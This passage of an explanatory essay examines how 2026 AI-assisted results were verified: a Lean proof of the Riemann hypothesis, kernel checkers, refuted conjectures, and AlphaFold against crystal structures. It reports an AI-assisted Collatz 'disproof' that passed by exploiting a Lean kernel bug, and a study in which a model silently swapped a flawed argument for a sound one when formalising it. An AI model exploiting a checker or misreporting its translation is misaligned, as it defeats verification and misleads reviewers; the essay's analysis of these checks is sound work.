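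The third question is whether the code proves the statement that people have vetted. Lean lets users introduce their own notation and definitions, so a file can contain the words "theorem: Riemann hypothesis" and still prove something else. For example, someone could give a different function a familiar name, and the theorem statement would look right to a reader.

To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof and uses only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a mode of a checker called con-leche, then compared the challenge with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, including the definitions they rely on. The statements matched in both checks. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms. A hidden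 "sorry" would have appeared as an extra assumption.

These checks also answer J. L. Nielsen's objection, raised in a manuscript on the day of the release, that the proof is invalid because some of the definitions inside it are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responded with an independent build and an audit of what the theorem depends on. A trivial definition inside a proof can make an intermediate result less interesting than its name suggests, but it cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel rejects any step that needs more than the earlier steps established. Triviality matters only in the definitions that the final statement uses, and those come from Mathlib.

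### Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

The last of Buzzard's questions was a real concern, because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof four months earlier. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that passed Lean's kernel with no gaps.

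The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which did not check one part of certain complicated definitions and so could miss an expression there that broke the rules (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls this a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. The bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction, so the kernel could have accepted a proof of anything, including the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the bug.

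The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but the outdated version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week earlier. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared such checkers to a spare car that breaks down too. But de Moura's account, two days later, reports that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI model specialised in security to find further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

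For the Riemann proof, people therefore ran several checkers. Between them, Sutherland's table and the joint statement report these results:

| Checker | Written in | Relation to the other checkers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | The standard | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Rust | Independently written | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
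| con-leche | Lean | Has its own proof of correctness | Accepted the whole proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | Translated from con-leche | Accepted the proof by the next day |

The five acceptances are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July because it copied that part of the design. Its acceptance adds little on points where it would agree with the official kernel whether or not the kernel was right, just as a follower's agreement adds little to the claims of Goldman's guru.

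Con-leche's developers have a formal proof that every set of definitions and theorems it accepts describes something that exists in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction describes nothing, so a program that works this way cannot accept one. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that con-ron exists to guard against this by following the same method in another programming language, whose software is very unlikely to have the same bug.

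Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. That proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, which set theory cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. But a contradiction in set theory would remove the foundation of most modern mathematics, not just of this theorem. For programming mistakes to make the Riemann proof wrong, several different programs would all have to wrongly accept it, including two designed to exclude such mistakes. Breitner, who developed con-leche, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

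Alpöge and Claude have therefore proved the Riemann hypothesis. The checkers verified the proof, and people confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians have meant by the hypothesis since 1859. A 940-page human-written draft proof that appeared on the same day had no formal version, so people had to judge its validity by reading it.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

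Many AI-generated results come with both a written proof and a Lean version, but the Lean version can fail as a check on the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that an AI system required to produce compiling code may replace a bad argument with a good one in the Lean version without saying so.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave an OpenAI model a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0, the wrong factoring gives −1, while the correct value is 1. The model's Lean code used the correct factoring and compiled. Somebody who saw only that the Lean version compiled would conclude that the original proof was sound.

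Similar mismatches occur in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than appear in the result, while the Lean proof uses five, which makes the Lean version of that step weaker. Elsewhere, the two proofs reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper because the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

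They also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Because this result covers all texts, including ones that nobody would write, it does not show how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers. The documented mismatches are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

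None of this affects a theorem that Lean has checked. The researchers accept that the Navier–Stokes code proves the theorem, and their own polynomial example has a valid formal proof even though the written one is wrong. The Riemann proof avoids the problem for now because it has no written version that could differ from it. Once mathematicians write one, the Lean code will not guarantee that it is free of mistakes.

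### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof they could not read. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that it should help them see why the theorem is true. They think proofs have a special status because they let a person believe a result without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle each of them can check a proof. No individual can check this proof's 17 million lines of code except by running more software.

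Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians develop their intuitions by trying and failing to refute claims, and that they lose this benefit when a computer certifies the result for them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for the real aim of human understanding. Counting proofs was a fair way to measure progress towards that aim when people had to understand a problem to solve it, but an AI system can now produce the proof without the understanding.

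This is a case of question mismatch. The Lean proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but many mathematicians had mainly wanted to know why. The objection is right about what the proof has given them so far, but it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede themselves acknowledge that ordinary written proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

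Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A proof can serve those purposes before anyone understands it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the guarantee that it always gives the right answer depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. That guarantee no longer needs the assumption, and neither do many other results that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis for the zeta function or for Dirichlet L-functions.

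Understanding can also come later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had come to understand an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis in October. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. Tao put the Riemann proof last, but added that it at least had a human author who could help. Alpöge intends to study the argument and write it up properly, and he expects much shorter versions to follow. By December, the number theorist Jack Thorne had given a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theatre in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

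Volunteers trimmed the code from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million, and Anthropic then used Claude to produce a more readable edition of 478,000 lines (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). At 50 lines to a page, that edition would still fill more than 9,500 pages. Contributors made more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days, but the proof got no shorter.

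## When AI contradicted mathematicians: refuted conjectures and a flawed draft proof

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof did not contradict them. Other AI results in 2026 contradicted specialists' beliefs or revealed flaws in work that a specialist had spent months examining. Mathematicians could check most of these results even though they had failed to find them.

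The easiest to check appeared in July, when Levent Alpöge posted a formula on social media and credited it to Fable, an Anthropic model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints the post. The formula is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939. The conjecture is about functions that turn several numbers into equally many new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function is reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output. Fable's function turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

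(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm in a few minutes that the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) both give (2, 6, 0). Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but is routine calculus. Nobody has to trust Fable, or know how it found the function, to accept the counterexample. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the function disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open.

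Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A list of 1,000 numbers contains 166,167,000 groups of three, so finding three that add up to zero may take a long search. Anyone shown the right three can confirm them with two additions.

### Two assumptions about speed

Computer scientists call that search problem 3SUM: given n numbers, decide whether any three of them add up to zero. A program can sort the list and then, for each number, search inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it, which avoids trying every group of three. That takes about n steps for each of the n numbers, or n² in all. Another classic problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The standard method takes about n³ steps for n points.

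For decades, nobody found a substantially faster method for either problem, and researchers began to assume that none exists. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The shortest-paths hypothesis is the same, but with an exponent of 3−ε. Both hypotheses allow smaller savings, and researchers had found several.

Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, counted these among the three main hypotheses of fine-grained complexity, the field that studies exactly how much time it takes to solve problems. Researchers used them to explain why no one had found faster algorithms for other problems. If a faster algorithm for some geometry problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, then the 3SUM hypothesis implies that neither exists. Dozens of results took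 this form. But Lipton (2014), in *the 3sum assumption is wrong*, took a new result on 3SUM as evidence that a faster algorithm should exist.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their algorithms take at most about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

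These savings have no practical use at present. For a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the step count by about 1 percent, before counting fixed overhead that the authors describe as "enormous". It would halve the step count only once n had 377 digits. But the hypotheses ruled out any fixed reduction of the exponent, so even a reduction of 0.0008 refutes the 3SUM hypothesis.

The hypotheses are refuted by the proof that the algorithm's number of steps stays below the limit for all n. Timing the algorithm on a computer could not have refuted them, because they concern lists and networks of every size and a computer can run only some of them. To defend the hypotheses, someone would have to find a false step in the proof. Citing the many experts who had believed them would not help, because the experts' main reason was that decades of searching had turned up no such algorithm, and one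 has now been found.

It may never have been as strong a reason as one would think from the number of believers. Most believers were relying on the same failed attempts, so each additional one added little evidence, as with the followers of Goldman's guru. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. If so, there was little progress partly because people worked on the problem less.

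### How the new algorithm works

Earlier research had shown how to turn both problems into a question about triangles in a network. That question is equivalent to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries in the resulting huge table are needed. The two obvious methods were to calculate the needed entries one at a time or to use a fast method that calculates every entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many had come to regard the triangle problem as "one of the most reliably hard problems" in the field.

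The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which breaks one large multiplication into smaller ones, breaks those up in turn, and assembles the full table from the pieces. The new version skips every branch that leads only to unwanted entries. This does not obviously save much, since most pieces contribute to many entries. Most of the proof consists of counting the pieces that the wanted entries need and showing that there are few enough.

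The researchers had tried similar ideas with different multiplication formulas and failed, but they could check Claude's version, explain it to non-specialists and extend it. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed within the month.

Many results that relied on the two hypotheses have lost their support, but they may still be true. One such result was that no fast algorithm can decide whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line. A fast algorithm for that problem would give one for 3SUM, but a fast algorithm for 3SUM doesn't necessarily give one for that problem, so whether one exists is now an open question. The third main hypothesis, about a problem in logic, is unaffected.

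### When one counterexample is not enough

A single function was enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but some conjectures allow exceptions of any fixed size. Disproving those takes an infinite sequence of examples and a proof about the whole sequence.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, the prevailing belief since Paul Erdős worked on the problem was that arrangements based on a square grid are essentially the best possible. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows like a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

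In November 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about shapes with flat sides, such as cubes and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Getting from one corner of a cube to the opposite corner means travelling along at least three edges. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that the number of edges needed to get between any two corners of such a shape is at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, a shape with 86 sides in 43 dimensions. That left open the weaker polynomial version, which says that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed power of the number of sides.

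The evidence on this weaker version was mixed, and a specialist could reasonably have believed either answer. The known counterexamples exceeded Hirsch's original limit by only a few percent, which gave little reason to expect very long paths. But the best proven limits, which built on 1992 work by Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman, grew faster than any fixed power. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, called the conjecture one of the field's two big open problems in her post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The disproof settled an open question rather than overturning a consensus.

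The disproof has to show that path lengths eventually outgrow every fixed power. No single shape could show this, because some higher power would always allow for its longest path. Lean checked the argument that path lengths do grow this way. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints, moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape. The disproof implies that, whatever rule the method uses to choose the next edge, there are problems on which the number of steps outgrows every fixed power.

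These successes don't show how often AI is right when it contradicts mathematicians. A search for counterexamples to a true conjecture finds nothing, and failed searches are rarely publicized. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all the conjectures that the models had tried to refute.

### A 940-page draft

On November 20, 2026, hours after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft called *The Music of the Primes*. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on it for about 12 years without using AI. It was meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a wider range of functions than Alpöge's code covers. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been examining the draft closely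 for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more experts before announcing anything.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. In his view, these problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

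Some of the draft's problems were obvious. APPSO (2026), in *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢*, found that page 514, under a heading about putting the pieces together, contained only a footnote reading "Include section." Chapter 13, which should have derived the hypothesis from the earlier results, was two pages long, with empty headings and a note to state and prove the main theorem. Chapter 14 relied on a theorem from Chapter 13 that the draft never stated.

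In 1998, Alain Connes found a formula that relates the primes to the zeros of the zeta function, but it worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo wanted to extend it to all primes. One reader, who went through the draft with an AI tool, judged the first six chapters largely complete and thought they might contain a real contribution. But the draft lacked the hardest part, the extension to all primes, which is nearly equivalent to the generalized Riemann hypothesis itself.

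Other objections concerned possible errors in Masullo's draft. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) cites a summary by the mathematician John Baez, according to which a key calculation might be wrong and another conclusion did not follow from the argument for it.

Masullo responded that the draft was not fit to submit or circulate. He knew it contained many errors and had planned to spend about a year revising it. Conrad said it was "undergoing major revision", as quoted in Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and that experts could not judge the method until the revision was done. The AI-assisted readers had therefore contradicted an encouraging interim report on a draft that both its author and its main reader knew was unfinished, rather than a completed expert review.

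### Which objections settle something

Page 514 of the draft is empty, so the draft is not a complete proof. Anyone can confirm this by opening the file, and it doesn't matter whether an AI model or a student noticed it first. It also doesn't matter how many experts think the draft looks promising, because their opinion can't supply the missing argument.

A suspected miscalculation can't settle a dispute until someone who understands the subject has redone the calculation. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, Persiflage (2026) did not take the AI reports of "serious" errors at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. A confirmed error invalidates the argument as written, but the method may still work. In 1993, a referee found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and Wiles repaired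 it the following year with Richard Taylor's help.

Persiflage also doubted the draft because of second-hand reports that Masullo had made ambitious claims before, though he had never met Masullo and told readers to take this with "a massive grain of salt". Such doubts can help a busy mathematician decide what to read, but they can't show that a proof is wrong, because they don't depend on its contents. Alpöge's outline gave experts at least as much reason for doubt, but his theorem turned out to be correct.

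Pointing to a specific step also may not end a dispute if the two sides disagree about whether the step is valid. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which relates the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. Critics, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, identified where they believed the argument had a gap. But Mochizuki had a distinguished record, and few others could follow the proof. Wellesley College described an impasse in which mathematicians neither accepted the proof nor regarded it as entirely invalid. A proof checker would not leave a disputed step in that state, because it accepts a step only after someone has explained why it is valid in a form that a machine can follow.

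## Physical measurement: a crystal structure corrected after an AlphaFold prediction

Nobody can prove what shape a protein has, so laboratories have to measure it. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicted a structure that differed from one a laboratory had already worked out by experiment. The laboratory rechecked its measurements, found that they fitted the prediction better where the two structures differed, and corrected its own.

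A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. A residue's backbone atoms join it to its neighbours, and its side chain, one of 20 common kinds, sticks out from the backbone. Anyone with the gene can read off the order of the residues, but working out the shape by experiment may take years.

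### A contest with withheld answers

A contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has compared predicted structures with measured ones every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure, or have solved one but not published it, give the organisers the order of its residues. Teams then predict the structure without seeing the experimental result. In 2020 they usually had three weeks, and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors judge the predictions against the measured structures. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026), assessors cannot compete in the parts they judge.

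AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, has helped to pay for CASP. Its one-time gift would support the contest for about a year, according to a STAT report reposted on a forum (boboviz, 2025). But the measured structures come from dozens of outside laboratories, so a sponsor has little room to influence the scores.

Withholding the structures matters because an AI model may have seen any published structure in training. General-purpose language models can now predict protein structures too, and under the conditions of early CASP rounds they beat the best automatic methods of that time. But the structures from those rounds have long been public, and Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* attributes the models' success to memory. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known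 sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not.

### How GDT_TS works

CASP's best-known score, GDT_TS, measures how well two backbones match. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the percentage of residues whose alpha carbons are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

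GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 60 percent of residues are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 92 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83. A residue that is 3 Å out of place counts towards two of the four percentages, so it gets half credit. A residue more than 8 Å out of place gets no credit, however far out it is, so a single loose end of the chain doesn't ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction.

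Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) write in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* that a prediction scoring above 50 usually has the right overall backbone fold. They expected a practical ceiling of about 90, because the measured structures also contain errors. The best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. In 2020, the best prediction exceeded 90 for about two-thirds of the 96 scored structures. Nearly all of these predictions were AlphaFold2's, and another team outscored it on only four targets.

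Predictions of single proteins have improved little since then. In the 2024 round, predictors got every overall fold right, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, but the top scores hardly rose. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that predictions for most proteins already match the measured structures as closely as experimental error allows. If they are right, CASP now has the answer-key problem, where a prediction more accurate than the measured structure gains nothing and may lose points.

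The ceiling probably doesn't explain every shortfall. For 21 of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins in that round, even the best prediction scored below 90, and 18 of those came from proteins with at least 500 residues. Either large proteins are still harder to predict or their measured structures are less accurate, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Predictions of other kinds of structure have more obvious room for improvement. Many proteins work in complexes with other molecules. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 percent of the complexes as highly challenging, especially those of an antibody bound to its target. Each team got only about a quarter of these right. Predictions of RNA were poor unless someone had already solved a similar structure.

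For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers looked for targets in such areas, so a lower average score than in 2024 would not mean that the methods had got worse. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising of their structures. A first place shows that the team's predictions were more accurate than its rivals', but even the best prediction of an antibody complex can be inaccurate.

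### From X-ray spots to a published structure

Most of the structures CASP used in 2020 came from X-ray crystallography. The experimenter grows a crystal containing many copies of the protein and fires X-rays at it. The crystal scatters the X-rays into a pattern of spots, and a detector records the brightness of each. These diffraction data are the raw measurement, and they stay the same even if someone later changes their conclusions about the protein.

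A computer can turn the spots into an electron density map, which shows where electrons are concentrated in the crystal and therefore roughly where the atoms are. But the calculation needs each wave's phase (where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves), which the detector doesn't record. *AlphaFold two years on* describes one common solution, which is to borrow approximate phases from a known or predicted structure that closely resembles the protein. Another solution uses the distinctive way certain atoms, such as selenium, scatter X-rays.

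The last layer is the atomic model, a list of atom positions. To build it, a person or a program threads the chain of residues through the map and decides which bulge is which side chain. Scientists usually mean this model when they refer to a protein's structure, and they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive whose entries most other researchers treat as correct. The map often leaves little choice about how to thread the chain at a resolution of 1.5 Å, but at 3 Å neighbouring atoms blur together, and two different ways of threading it may both look reasonable.

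Crystallographers have two main ways to check the model against the data. One is a number called R, which measures the average mismatch between the spots' recorded strengths and those the model implies. They also calculate R for a small share of the spots kept out of the fitting, and call this R-free. Lower values are better for both. The other check is a difference map, which subtracts the model's electron density from the density in the data. A peak in the map marks electrons missing from the model.

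### Two prolines in target T1070

The virus CBA120 infects the bacterium *E. coli* using four kinds of spike on its tail. Osnat Herzberg's group at the University of Maryland had solved the structure of the first 335 residues of one spike, which attach it to the tail and hold the other spikes. CASP used this segment as target T1070 in 2020. The group describes the later correction to the structure in its section of Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues (2021), *Computational models in the service of X‐ray and cryo‐electron microscopy structure determination*.

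The group's first crystals gave a map at a resolution of 3.2 Å, and a program traced the chain through it. The group then used the resulting structure to obtain phases for better crystals, which gave a map at 2.6 Å. A tracing mistake from the first stage carried over into the second.

The mistake involved two residues, 236 and 239, both the amino acid proline. The link between a residue and the one before it can be trans, where the chain enters and leaves on opposite sides of the link, or cis, where it enters and leaves on the same side and so bends sharply. Only about one proline in 15 is cis. Herzberg's group had modeled proline 239, which sits on a tight turn, as cis and proline 236 as trans, while AlphaFold2 predicted the reverse. Both versions had one cis proline, so the rarity of the cis form was no reason to prefer either.

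The fitting had gone well overall, but the group's own difference map already had a strong peak near residue 247, an isoleucine. The peak meant that there were more electrons there, or electrons in different places, than the structure allowed for. An overall figure like R would barely reflect such an error, because 20 misplaced residues are only 6 percent of 335.

The group found the tracing error by comparing the prediction with its own structure. The group then switched the two prolines, so that 236 became cis and 239 trans, and shifted their positions, which required moving twenty residues. The old version had placed this stretch of the chain two residues off. After the correction, tyrosine 249 occupied the place where isoleucine 247 had been, and the peak disappeared. A tyrosine side chain has eight non-hydrogen atoms and an isoleucine side chain has four, so a tyrosine would naturally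 account for density that an isoleucine couldn't fill.

Herzberg's group had collected the diffraction data before seeing the prediction, and AlphaFold2's developers had no part in collecting them. The prediction gave the group a place to look and a change to try, but the density settled the dispute. AlphaFold2's high scores on other proteins would have been a reason to take its version seriously, but they could not have shown that it was right about these two prolines. In an email that began "Unbelievable," Herzberg reported the correction to the organisers, despite having good reason to prefer the original structure.

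The density map depended partly on the group's judgment, because its phases came partly from the group's structure. Phases taken from a structure tend to make the map look more like that structure, so a strong peak that contradicted the group's version was good evidence of a mistake. The peak's disappearance is slightly weaker evidence for the new version, because the new map used phases from that version. But if the new version had been wrong, 20 residues with side chains of various sizes would probably have left peaks elsewhere.

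AlphaFold2's prediction was wrong elsewhere in the same protein. It missed the shape of the first 19 residues and placed the flexible links between the protein's parts so that the parts would overlap when three copies joined to form the spike. Adopting the whole prediction because it was right about the prolines would have corrected one error but introduced several others.

Other reference structures have proved doubtful in the same way. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measures which atoms are close to each other in a dissolved protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report in their overview that, for one of the three NMR targets in 2020, the best predictions agreed better with those measurements than the laboratory's own structure did. In 2024, an assessor compared predictions and laboratory structures with maps from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules without a crystal,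 and suggested possible improvements to three of the laboratories' structures. These cases don't show how often the laboratory's structure is wrong, because nobody has checked every disagreement in this way.

Predictions can also help laboratories that have data but no structure, but circularity is then a bigger worry because a map that starts from a prediction may be biased towards it. One group had crystals of FoxB, a bacterial protein involved in taking up iron, but could build only 60 to 70 percent of its backbone. More than 30 predictions from CASP's automatic servers failed to give usable phases before one from AlphaFold2 worked. Because of the risk of bias, the group also checked its structure against the distinctive scattering of particular atoms, which comes from the crystal and not from AlphaFold2.

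### When the density contradicts AlphaFold

Cases like T1070 led some researchers to argue that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the deposited structures used to grade it. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested predictions against 102 electron density maps made without using the deposited structures. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes the automated procedure that produced the maps. The procedure starts from the protein's sequence and diffraction data, then alternates between predicting the structure and rebuilding it to fit the data.

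Since the procedure starts from AlphaFold's predictions, any bias left in the maps should favour AlphaFold. The choice of maps should also favour it, because the researchers kept those whose rebuilt structures had an R-free of 0.30 or better, which the procedure is more likely to reach when it starts from a good prediction.

Even so, the deposited structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did. Their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap arose because some predictions were right in detail but slightly bent, or had whole sections of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. When the researchers smoothly distorted the predictions to remove these differences, their average correlation rose only to 0.67.

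They then compared side chains, moving each predicted one onto the deposited backbone so that a bent backbone would not count as a side-chain error. Among residues that AlphaFold had predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20 percent of the side chains differed from the deposited ones by more than 1.5 Å. For about a third of those, or 7 percent of the total, the prediction was clearly incompatible with the density. The researchers think the true share of wrong side chains is between 7 and 20 percent.

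Some difference is normal even between two good experiments. As a baseline, Terwilliger and his co-authors used pairs of structures of the same protein from crystals with different packing.

| Comparison | AlphaFold against a crystal structure | Same protein in two crystal forms |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone difference | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Median backbone difference after removing distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
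| Side chains more than 1.5 Å apart | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the density | 7% | 2% |

The second row is a good result for AlphaFold because over short distances its predicted backbone is about as good as another crystal structure, but its predicted side chains are not. This matters for drug design because side chains do much of the binding to other molecules. The papers that first described these proteins singled out 733 residues by name, mostly for their function, and AlphaFold's predictions for 7 percent of them were incompatible with the density, so its errors were no rarer among these important residues than elsewhere.

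AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score of up to 100. For residues scoring above 90, the median error in the alpha carbon's position was 0.6 Å, but 10 percent were more than 2 Å out. For those scoring between 70 and 80, the median error was 1.5 Å, and a third were more than 2 Å out. The score therefore helps in deciding which parts to distrust, but in one protein six consecutive residues missed the density badly although all six scored above 90.

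The researchers counted side chains for which the prediction fitted clearly worse than the deposited structure, but not cases like T1070, in which the deposited structure fitted worse. The 7 percent therefore doesn't show how often AlphaFold is right when it disagrees with a laboratory, though the large gap in overall correlation makes it very unlikely that cases like T1070 are typical. The study also covers only predictions from 2023 or earlier. AlphaFold3 has come out since, but CASP's 2024 results show only a modest improvement over AlphaFold2.

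The study and CASP's scores can both be right because they measure different things. GDT_TS ignores side chains and averages over the whole protein. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the virus that causes chickenpox. The best server prediction of one of its surface proteins scored 90, with an average error of about 1.6 Å. But the errors were about 5 Å and 3 Å in two regions where an antibody attaches, which mattered most to the laboratory that had measured the protein. Despite its excellent score, the prediction was a poor guide to how the antibody works.

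### What a crystal leaves open

A density map is an average over all the copies of the protein in the crystal. Where the copies differ, the density blurs or disappears. The FoxB group found no density for a 17-residue loop and left the loop out of its structure. Terwilliger and his co-authors discuss another protein, whose density breaks off at residue 102, near where the deposited structure and the prediction diverge. The chain probably takes several shapes there, and the predicted one may be among them. In such places there is no single structure to score a prediction against, so the density map provides only partial ground truth.

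Crystallizing a protein can also change its shape. In T1070, three copies of the spike join together, and in the crystal one section of each copy splayed outwards. This would have kept the section from holding another spike, which is its function. In a second crystal, of a shorter version of the protein, those sections were packed closely together. The splayed arrangement was therefore probably an artefact of the first crystal, even though the density showed it correctly.

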